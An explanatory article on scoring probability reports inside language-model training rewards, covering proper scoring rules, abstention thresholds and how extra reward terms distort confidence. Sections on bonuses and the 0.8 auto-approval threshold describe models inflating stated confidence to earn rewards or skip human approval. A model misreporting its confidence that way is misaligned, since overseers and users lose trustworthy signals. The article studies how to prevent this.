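# When Adding Reward Terms Preserves or Breaks the Incentive to Report Probabilities Truthfully

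## Background: scoring probability reports inside a training reward

A language model can answer a question and also state, as a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the answer is right. To make that number meaningful, developers can score it against the outcome and add the score to the training reward for answering correctly. Meteorologists and statisticians developed this kind of scoring for weather forecasts from 1950 onwards. Applying it to language models is more complicated because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts, and because the training procedure may weight, clip, rescale and compare rewards before they affect the model.

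Suppose a model is asked what year the astronomer Ole Rømer died. It answers 1710, which is right, and states a confidence of 0.9. The *task reward*, the part of the reward given for success, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gets 1. It would also have gotten 1 if it had stated a confidence of 0.2. If it had answered 1711, it would have gotten 0 at any confidence.

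The *report* q is the probability of success that the model states. The *outcome* a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *success chance* p is the true probability, given what the model can know, that its answer is right. The year 1710 is correct, so a value of p strictly between 0 and 1 makes sense only because the model has limited information and computation. The expected task reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, which does not depend on q.

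*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfident guessing to this gap. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful answer, and declining to answer earns as little as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing or sounding sure. This hurts people who rely on the answers. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a model that claims 95 percent certainty but is right half the time, which leaves its users with no signal to look for a second opinion.

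### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a function S(q, a) that gives a number for each pair of report and outcome. When the success chance is p, a report of q has the expected score

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Higher scores are better here, as in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) instead treats the score as a penalty to minimize. Damani and colleagues also use a penalty, which they subtract from the reward.

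A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper does very little to encourage truthful reports. The task reward, treated as a score for q, is constant, so it is proper because an honest report scores as well as any other. Another weak rule gives a score of 1 when the report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. When p = 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all have an expected score of 0.7.

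Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. The linear score, for example, rewards the model with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, which is q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p = 0.7, an honest report receives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a report of 1 receives 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities.

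Glenn Brier met the practical version of this at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters often found it easier to analyse how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and so they hedged. The remedy was squared error. For an answer that is right or wrong, and with the sign turned so that higher is better, the *Brier score* is

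S(q, a) = −(q − a)².

The expected score for reporting q is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to −q² + 2pq − p. Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore has a single maximum, at q = p.

The *log score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to a 1952 paper by Good, is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. It is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals (p − q)/(q(1 − q)). The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score again peaks at q = p.

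With a success chance of 0.7 and natural logarithms, the expected values are:

| Report q | Task reward | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, both expected scores are highest when it reports 0.7. Reporting 1 instead lowers the expected Brier score by 0.09, and the Brier score never falls below −1. The log score is minus infinity when the model reports 1 and is wrong, so the 0.3 chance of being wrong makes the expected log score minus infinity as well.

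### The expected score of an honest forecaster

When a forecaster reports honestly (q = p), the expected score depends only on p, and we write it as G(p). For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and has a minimum of −0.25 at p = 1/2. For the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is also zero at both ends and has a minimum of about −0.69 at p = 1/2. Both functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never goes below the curve.

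This holds for every proper rule. For a fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p, running from S(q, 0) at p = 0 to S(q, 1) at p = 1. Reporting honestly gives the highest expected score at every p, so G is the maximum of these lines, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. The line for a report q touches G at p = q and never rises above it. The gap between G and the line at p is the expected score lost by reporting q instead of p; for the Brier score it is (q − p)². *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates this with a curve and its tangents.

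The construction also runs in reverse. Draw any bounded convex curve G between 0 and 1, take its tangent at q, and read off the height of the tangent at the two ends:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. The two heights form a proper scoring rule, and every proper rule can be built this way, apart from technicalities about infinite scores. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. John McCarthy characterized proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, Leonard Savage developed the representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous general version.

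For the Brier score the slope is 2q − 1, and the two formulas return −(1 − q)² and −q², as they should. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so their Brier curve is twice as deep.)

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) = G′(q). The slope of the curve at q is therefore the extra score a model that reports q gets for being right instead of wrong. The slope is negative on the left half of the Brier curve. For example, a model that reports 0.2 scores −0.04 if its answer is wrong and −0.64 if it is right.

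### Adding the score to the task reward

A weather forecaster can live with that negative slope, because it gives the forecaster no way to make it rain or stay dry. A language model is in a different position, and the running example shows why. It is the *combined reward* that Damani and colleagues used in training, the task reward plus a Brier score:

a − (q − a)²

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.1. In general, the score from the scoring rule is multiplied by a *weight* λ and then added to the task reward. Here λ is 1. A combined reward like this should meet two conditions.

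- The *honest-report condition*: for any given answer, the expected combined reward is highest at q = p.
- The *best-effort condition*: among honestly reported answers, a higher success chance never earns a lower expected reward.

The honest-report condition holds here because, for a given answer, the task reward adds the same amount, p, to the expected Brier score of every report. At p = 0.7, reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 now have expected total rewards of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.40, so they rank in the same order as before.

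The best-effort condition has no counterpart in ordinary weather forecasting, because the atmosphere determines the forecaster's p, whereas a model chooses its p when it chooses its answer. Under the Brier score alone, G is highest at p = 0 and p = 1, so certain failure scores as well as certain success. Suppose a model can answer 1710 and report its 0.7 chance of success, or answer "banana" and report 0. Both reports are honest, but the first has an expected Brier score of −0.21 and the second scores 0, so the model does better by answering "banana". With the task reward included, an honest report receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so 1710 now has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0 for "banana". Damani and colleagues prove that their reward meets both conditions.

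Economists found the same problem with human experts who influence what they predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action to a client and also predicts the outcome. Suppose the best action leaves m outcomes equally likely, and a poor action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under their version of the quadratic score, where a perfect prediction earns 1, honest predictions earn 1/m for the best action and 1 for the poor one, so the expert does better by recommending the poor action. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will ship, which may give someone a financial incentive to sabotage the product. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes the same point about agents that optimize for predictive accuracy, which have an incentive to steer their principal towards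 more predictable actions.

McCarthy seems to have had the solution from the start. In a letter about his 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) describes a weatherman who can run experiments at his own expense. The client wants him to report honest probabilities and to run the experiments the client would have run. McCarthy's solution combines "selling the weatherman our business" with a fair side bet on the weather. In the combined reward, the task reward likewise gives the model a stake in success, and the scoring rule is the bet.

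Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in their setting, the rules that work are exactly those that give or sell the expert shares in the client's project. The running example has this form. Since a is 0 or 1, a² equals a, and the reward a − (q − a)² simplifies to 2qa − q². Reporting q is therefore equivalent to buying 2q shares for a total price of q², where each share pays 1 if the answer is right. At a report of q, the next small fraction of a share sells at a price of q per share and has an expected value of p per share, so the model maximizes its expected reward by buying until q reaches p. A model that holds shares also gains from giving a better answer.

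Under their characterization, a rule that is safe whatever the expert believes can strictly reward honesty about the expected utility of the recommended action, but about no other feature of that action's outcomes. This is no restriction for a question with only a right and a wrong answer, because the expected utility is p, but it is one when outcomes are richer, unless the client knows more. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) covers a client who knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some amount Δ. The client can then pay for utility first and add a strictly proper score whose size stays within Δ, which is too small to change which action the expert favours.

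### From the reward to the trained model

Reinforcement learning improves a model's reports step by step rather than solving for the best one. At each step, it samples responses from the model, computes a reward for each, and converts the rewards into *advantages*, which determine how much more or less likely training makes each response. Then it adjusts the model's parameters and repeats the process with new questions. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others in its *group*, the responses to the same question. For example, suppose a group has four responses, all with a confidence of 0.9, and three are right. The rewards are 0.99 for each right answer and −0.81 for the wrong one, with a mean of 0.54. Subtracting the mean gives each right answer an advantage of 0.45 and the wrong one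 −1.35.

The two conditions describe the optimum of the reward, the behaviour that would earn the most, but training may not reach it. Training can strengthen only the reports that the model samples, it stops after a limited number of steps, and it covers only some kinds of question. A model trained on a reward that meets both conditions can therefore still report inaccurate probabilities.

Researchers check for this by measuring *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, eight in ten of them are right. The 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 were poorly calibrated. They were grouped into five bands by stated probability, and it rained no more than half the time in any band, including the one from 0.8 to 1.

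The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. With ten bins, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question their model had trained on and an average of 0.21 across six other datasets. Honest reporting maximizes their reward on all of these datasets.

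A model can have a low ECE even if its reports are uninformative. If it is right 62 percent of the time and reports 0.62 for every answer, its ECE is zero, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to trust. Brier had the same concern about rain forecasts. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have matched the observed frequency. On his scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, that forecaster would have scored 0.42. The forecasts in his example, which distinguished wet days from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19.

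## Which added terms leave the honest report optimal

Training rewards usually include terms besides a task reward and a scoring rule, such as bonuses for useful answers and penalties for bad formatting or length. Any of these terms can change which report has the highest expected reward. We can test the honest-report condition by holding the answer fixed, so that p is constant, and finding the q that maximizes expected reward.

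### Terms that do no harm

Any term that does not depend on q is harmless because, like the task reward, it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every report. It may depend on the question, the answer or the outcome. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected value of a reward made of a correctness term and a score is highest at q = p if and only if the score is proper. A larger task reward therefore cannot fix an improper score. With the linear score, for example, a report of 1 still has the highest expected reward at p = 0.7, even if a right answer earns 100.

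Multiplying a proper rule by a positive weight scales every expected score by the same factor, so the honest report still scores best. The weight can differ between questions, but it must be the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose the Brier score counts double when the answer is right. A model that has probability p of being right and reports q then has an expected score of −2p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which peaks at q = 2p/(1 + p). With a 0.7 chance of being right, the model's best report is 0.82.

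A sum of proper rules is also proper, because an honest report maximizes the expected value of each one. If at least one of the rules is strictly proper, any other report has a lower expected score on that rule and no higher one on the others, so the sum is strictly proper too.

Ahmadian (2026) studies a sum of this kind in *Minimal Superior Penalties*. Under the Brier score, a forecast that ranks the right class first can score worse than one that narrowly ranks a wrong class first, which is a problem for a developer choosing between versions of a classifier. The remedy is an extra penalty for ranking the wrong class first, which for a right-or-wrong report applies whenever q falls on the wrong side of one half. The penalty is proper but not strictly proper, and adding it to the Brier score gives a strictly proper rule, provided a fixed convention settles ties.

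Without the proviso about ties, an honest report may not be optimal. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and a report of exactly 0.5 never incurs it. With p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.04. Reporting 0.5 avoids the penalty and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it is the better choice. Ahmadian notes that the released code for an earlier version of the metric does resolve ties in favour of the correct class.

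These rules let us check an unfamiliar reward by sorting its terms. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward of OpenForecaster, a system that trains language models to forecast news events. Apart from a format penalty, the reward is the sum of a constant 1, another 1 for a right answer, and a score of −(1 − q)² for a right answer or −(1 + q²) for a wrong one. The total is 2 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is 2a − (q − a)². This is a task reward of 2 for a right answer plus the Brier score, so the honest report is still best.

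### Bonuses that move the report

Now add a bonus of bq to λ times the Brier score, so that higher confidence earns more whatever the outcome. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2λ(p − q) + b, and it is zero at

q = p + b/(2λ).

With b = 0.1 and λ = 1, every report rises by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Someone who knew b and λ could subtract the shift, except from reports capped at 1.

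The size of the shift depends on the scoring rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a small bonus, the shift is roughly the slope of the bonus divided by λG″(p), where G″ is the curvature of the honest forecaster's expected score. This curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same bonus moves the report by about 0.025 at p = 0.5 and by less than 0.01 at p = 0.9.

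Adding a bonus that depends only on the report makes a proper scoring rule improper unless the bonus is constant. Let the reward be λS(q, a) + h(q), where S is proper and h is any function of the report, and let G(q) be an honest forecaster's expected score under S. For any proper rule, the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one equals the slope of the honest forecaster's expected reward. Here that difference is λG′(q), because h cancels, and the expected reward is λG(q) + h(q). If the new reward is proper, λG(q) + h(q) must therefore have slope λG′(q), so h must be constant. Lovén and colleagues derive the same result from the classical theory of scoring rules.

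Paying the bonus only on success does not help. The expected bonus is then bpq, the derivative is 2λ(p − q) + bp, and the best report is

q = p(1 + b/(2λ)),

again up to the limit of 1. The distortion now grows with p. In the language of shares, the bonus hands the model bq extra shares in its own success for nothing. Charging bq²/2 for them would restore honesty, because bqa − bq²/2 is just b/2 times the running reward, 2qa − q².

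Used alone as a reward, success multiplied by confidence encourages overstated confidence. Its expected value is pq, which rises with q for any p above zero, so the best report is always 1. The reward can still look sensible because it is highest for confident answers that prove correct.

Absolute error fails differently, by rewarding reports that are too extreme. The score −|q − a|, which is the linear score minus 1, has expected value −p + q(2p − 1). This rises with q when p is above one half and falls when p is below, so the best report is 1 or 0. Average absolute error is smallest at the median of the outcome, which is 1 when the outcome is usually 1, whereas average squared error is smallest at the mean, which is p. If a developer adds absolute error with weight c to λ times the Brier score, the best report is p + (c/λ)(p − 1/2), which is further from one half than p is.

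### A bonus for clearing a threshold

Many uses of confidence involve a cut-off. A coding agent might commit a change without human approval if its reported confidence is at least 0.8. If the reward also includes a bonus for acting without approval, the agent gets that bonus by reporting at least 0.8.

Suppose λ = 1 and any report of at least 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.04. A model with p below 0.8 can report p honestly, or it can report 0.8, which earns the bonus but worsens its expected Brier score by (0.8 − p)². The bonus outweighs this penalty when 0.8 − p is less than √0.04 = 0.2. A model with p between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore reports 0.8, while models outside that range report honestly.

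Unlike the shift from a linear bonus, this distortion cannot be undone, because a report of 0.8 might come from any p between 0.6 and 0.8. If those values are equally common, answers reported at 0.8 confidence are right about 70 percent of the time.

The table compares the best reports when λ = 1.

| Added term | Best report | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
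| 0.1 × q | p + 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 × q, on success only | 1.05p | 0.315 | 0.735 |
| −0.1 × absolute error | p + 0.1(p − 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.04 if q is at least 0.8 | 0.8 for p between 0.6 and 0.8, otherwise p | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A larger λ shrinks all these distortions, though it can also change which answer scores best. The linear shift falls in proportion to 1/λ, but the range affected by the threshold falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√λ. With λ = 4, only models with p between 0.7 and 0.8 inflate their reports.

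Lovén and colleagues tested for this bunching by sampling up to 32 responses from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, then keeping the response with the highest sum of Brier score and threshold bonus. They computed confidence from the probabilities of the response's tokens instead of asking the model for a number. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8 percent of the selected confidences lay between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 percent when they took a single response and 19.2 percent when they chose among the 32 at random. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, the mean squared error of the selected reports was 41 percent higher than with no bonus.

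This experiment involved no training, and the selection used the true outcomes. The experiment shows which reports the reward favours, but training might not reach them. Moving from 0.70 to 0.71 earns no bonus and slightly lowers the Brier score, so a method that makes only small changes can stay at the honest report. The bonus starts to affect training once the model sometimes samples a confidence above the threshold.

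The same experiment included a control for cases where nobody can check the answer. It replaced the Brier score with −q(1 − q), the score an honest forecaster reporting q would expect. This score depends only on the report and is highest when q is 0 or 1. Selecting on it gave an average confidence of 0.958 and a mean squared error of 0.603, compared with errors of 0.274 to 0.368 when selection used true outcomes.

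A user who cares only about the decision can compensate by raising the threshold. Suppose approval should go only to answers with p of at least 0.8, and approval is worth 0.01 to the model. Lovén and colleagues show that the threshold should then be 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9. Models with p between 0.8 and 0.9 inflate their reports to 0.9 to get approval, while models with p below 0.8 would lose more by inflating than they would gain from approval. The decisions are then correct, but some reports are still inflated. This method also requires approval to be worth the same on every question. If approval is worth 0.04, the threshold has to be 1, and if it is worth more, no threshold separates answers with p of at least 0.8 from the rest.

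### When the designer does not know the extra term

Boutilier analysed the same conflict for human experts. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will move a ceremony from the park to a private banquet hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. The forecaster maximizes the *net score*, which is the payment for the forecast plus the private benefit from the mayor's decision.

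Boutilier proves that the forecaster's honest report is optimal exactly when the net score is proper. The payment, which he calls a *compensation rule*, must therefore equal a proper score minus the private benefit. If the kickback is worth 0.04, the mayor can pay the forecaster a Brier score and deduct 0.04 whenever she rents the hall. She can keep her threshold secret if she promises to make the deduction once she has decided. Secrecy without the deduction weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it.

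Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, treat this theorem as one variant of a general result. The earlier picture of straight lines touching a convex curve applies to the expert's total payoff, no matter who pays each part. Frongillo and Kash also show that a scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no nearby report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The threshold bonus fails this local test when p is just below 0.8.

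The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. But a developer who writes every term of a reward can simply remove a bonus that depends on q. The problem returns when another model computes part of the reward. Lovén and colleagues point out that reward models trained on human preferences tend to give confident-sounding answers higher scores, and the developer may not know how much higher.

Partial knowledge of the expert's benefits still limits how far the best report can be from the truth. Suppose the designer knows each possible benefit to within an interval of width δ. Boutilier shows that misreporting can then gain the expert at most 2δ, or at most δ if the designer always deducts the same point of the interval, such as the midpoint. Under λ times the Brier score, reporting q when the expert believes p lowers the expected score by λ(q − p)². The best report is therefore within √(2δ/λ)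 of p, or within √(δ/λ) if the designer uses the same point throughout.

The threshold example reaches the tighter limit. If the designer knows only that the bonus is between 0 and 0.04, and deducts nothing, reports can be too high by as much as √0.04 = 0.2. Halving the largest possible error requires knowing the bonus four times as precisely. A designer who cares only about decisions has an easier option. Misreports then do harm only when they change a decision, so Boutilier suggests a scoring rule whose curve bends most sharply near the decision thresholds.

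### Format rewards and length penalties

A format reward gives the model a higher score for output that a program can read. Ye and colleagues used one when training a language model to search a news archive and forecast events. Their reward was a Brier score plus a format term that is zero for valid output and negative otherwise. A program checked that the forecast was valid JSON (a standard data format), that its probabilities were numbers, and that they added up to between 0.95 and 1.05. It also checked that the model called only tools that exist. Failing all the checks on the answer subtracted 1 from the reward, and calling only nonexistent tools subtracted 0.5.

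They prove that the format term leaves the best forecasting score unchanged if some policy (a way of responding to every question) achieves that score and passes every check. That policy incurs no penalties, so its total reward equals the best forecasting score. No policy can earn more, because the format term only subtracts from the forecasting score. Any policy that earns the same total must also have the best forecasting score and no penalties.

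The check on the sum of the probabilities depends on the reported numbers, but it is harmless because every honest forecast passes it. A rule that accepted only multiples of 0.1 would penalize some honest forecasts. For a model with p = 0.73, reporting 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0009, so any larger penalty for reporting 0.73 would make 0.7 the better report.

A format penalty may be too small to stop a model from leaving out its confidence. Suppose a response with no readable confidence received a Brier score of 0 and a format penalty of 0.1. A model with p = 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25 if it reports honestly, but would score −0.1 by leaving the confidence out. The proof does not apply here, since the policy with the best score would fail the format check. Ye and colleagues prevent this by giving unreadable forecasts the lowest possible score, −2 on their scale, in addition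 to the format penalty.

Their result concerns only the optimum. They note that the format term can still alter the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, and that a change may raise the total reward while lowering the forecasting score.

A length penalty cannot be zero for every good response, but it still leaves the honest report optimal if, for a given answer and reasoning, the shortest way of stating each confidence has the same length. Stating the confidence in a fixed field with two decimal places roughly satisfies this condition. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model departs from its starting behaviour, generally differs between reports because the starting model gives some numbers more probability than others.

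Suppose instead that the model must write a 40-token explanation of its doubts whenever it reports less than 0.8, and that each token lowers the reward by 0.001. Reporting at least 0.8 then avoids a 0.04 penalty, which is exactly equivalent to the threshold bonus, so models with p between 0.6 and 0.8 report 0.8. If the explanation is optional, the model can omit it and still report p.

Length penalties can also make honest reports less informative. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right and could use 200 tokens to check its answer. The check would raise that chance to 0.95 two times in three, and lower it to 0.2 otherwise. Honest reports would have an expected Brier score of −0.085 with the check and −0.21 without it, a gain of 0.125. At 0.001 per token, the penalty for checking is 0.2, so the model gets a higher expected reward by skipping the check and reporting 0.7. Ye and colleagues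 call this kind of loss an *information gap*, as opposed to a *reporting gap*, in which the forecast differs from what the model's evidence supports. The report of 0.7 is honest, but it doesn't distinguish answers that would have passed the check from those that would have failed.

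## Rewards built from penalties at many confidence thresholds

So far, a right answer has earned a fixed task reward, with a separate score for the report. A designer may instead want the reward for a right answer to depend on the stated confidence q. If a right answer earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), the expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). In the running example, f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² and g(q) = −q².

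Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which pairs meet both the honest-report condition and the best-effort condition. They prove that a pair with continuous slopes f′ and g′ does so exactly when it passes three tests:

- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are the same function, which they call h(q).
- h(q) is never positive.
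- At the lowest possible report, f is at least as large as g.

The first two tests check whether an honest report maximizes the expected reward. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report q is pf′(q) + (1 − p)g′(q). Honesty can be optimal only if this derivative is zero at q = p, and the first test requires that for every p. The derivative then simplifies to (q − p)h(q). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and then falls, so the honest report gives the maximum. A positive h would make it the minimum instead.

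The third test concerns effort. As with any proper rule, an honest model's expected reward has slope f(p) − g(p). Passing the first two tests means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so if the slope is nonnegative at the lowest report, it is nonnegative everywhere.

Doubling the weight of the Brier score in the running example gives a reward that fails only the third test. With λ = 2, f(q) = 1 − 2(1 − q)² and g(q) = −2q². Both ratios equal −4, so honest reports are still optimal. But at q = 0, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The difference f − g is 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 1/4. So if a model honestly reports a p below 1/4, a slightly better answer lowers its expected reward.

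The tests can also be used to construct a reward. Suppose a right answer should earn exactly its stated confidence, f(q) = q. If a wrong answer earns 0, the best report is always 1, as the previous discussion of success multiplied by confidence showed. The first test supplies the missing penalty. Since f′ = 1, g′(q) must be q/(q − 1), and starting from g(0) = 0 this gives

g(q) = q + ln(1 − q).

A wrong answer now earns −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5 and −1.40 at 0.9. Tan and colleagues call this reward the *Brier-log hybrid* because it is close to half the running reward when confidence is low and resembles the log score when confidence is near 1.

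### A test with the option to abstain

The same rewards can be built from a simple exam rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues find that ordinary benchmarks create the same incentive to guess that Damani and colleagues found in training rewards. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

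A model that answers has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile from p = 2/3.) A model with p = 0.7 therefore expects 0.4 from answering at t = 0.5, but −0.2 at t = 0.75 and −2 at t = 0.9, so it should answer only at the lowest of these thresholds.

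Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because the harm of an error varies with the application and the user. Stating the penalty lets a model adapt to it instead of guessing how cautious to be.

### Averaging the tests

One such test reveals only whether p is above t. To obtain a full probability, a designer can ask for a report q and apply it to the tests at all thresholds at once. The model counts as answering every test with t below q and abstaining from the rest. If the test at t has weight w(t), the total rewards are

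f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Raising the report from q to slightly above q means answering one more test, the one with threshold q. This raises the expected reward if q is below p and lowers it if q is above p. The model therefore does best by answering only the tests up to p, which means reporting p honestly. A better answer raises p, which increases the expected reward on every test the model answers.

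For w(t) = 2(1 − t), the weights add up to f(q) = 2q − q². The factor 1 − t cancels the denominator of the penalty, so g(q) = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q². This is the running example, which is therefore a weighted average of abstention tests that gives less weight to tests with harsher penalties.

Tan and colleagues prove that every pair passing their three tests is an average of this kind plus two constants, f₀ for a right answer and g₀ for a wrong one, with f₀ at least as large as g₀. The weight w(t) is the slope of f at t. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived an almost identical formula in 1966 for rules that encourage honesty, but without the best-effort condition.

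The constants set a limit on the Brier weight. With weight λ, a right answer earns (1 − λ) + λ(2q − q²) and a wrong one earns −λq², so f₀ is 1 − λ and g₀ is 0. Since f₀ must be at least as large as g₀, the best-effort condition holds only if λ is at most 1. At λ = 1/2, half the reward is a fixed bonus for a right answer and half comes from the tests. At λ = 2, the constant 1 − λ is −1, so the model receives a fixed penalty for a right answer.

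### Training with a threshold in the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with both single tests and averages. They aimed for *behavioural calibration*, where a model answers when its chance of success is above the user's threshold and abstains otherwise.

Wu and colleagues first stated the confidence threshold t in the prompt. They drew t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question and used the rewards that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, but the training failed. The model refused at about the same rate at every threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on so many thresholds.

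*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and found a more specific cause. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, which divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. When there are two, the division erases the size of the gap between them, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Removing the division exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few high-threshold questions can dominate training.

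To remedy this, they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. The expected reward for answering becomes (1 − t)^(b−1)·(p − t), which is still positive exactly when p exceeds t. They raised b steadily from 0 to 1 so that training would start with a strong signal and finish with a stable one. At b = 1 the penalty for a wrong answer is t, which is never more than 1. Since they drew most thresholds evenly between 0 and 0.9, the final weighting is close to that of the running example.

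With these changes, one 4-billion-parameter model did adapt to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19 to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model clearly responded to the prompt, but at a threshold of 0.9 its answers should have been right at least 90 percent of the time.

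### Training on the average

After stated thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues had the model report a probability q and applied each threshold t afterwards. They multiplied the original test's scores by 2(1 − t) and then added 2t − 1, so a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 2t − 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This rescaling doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. Averaging the new scores evenly over t again gives the running reward, 2qa − q².

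They also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a reward based on logarithms. In terms of the original tests, the weight w(t) is proportional to 1/t. The total of 1/t is infinite if the thresholds start at 0, so they left out a small range at each end.

A third method estimated p without needing a stated confidence. They trained most of their models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that includes a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. The critic learns by minimizing squared error, so when the reward is success or failure, its prediction is an estimate of p.

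The table gives their results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE. The ranking column gives the probability that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
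| None beyond the original model | 0.291 | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Success only | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Even average of rescaled tests | 0.395 | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Extra weight near 0 and 1 | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Success only, critic's estimate as confidence | 0.387 | 0.061 | 0.881 |

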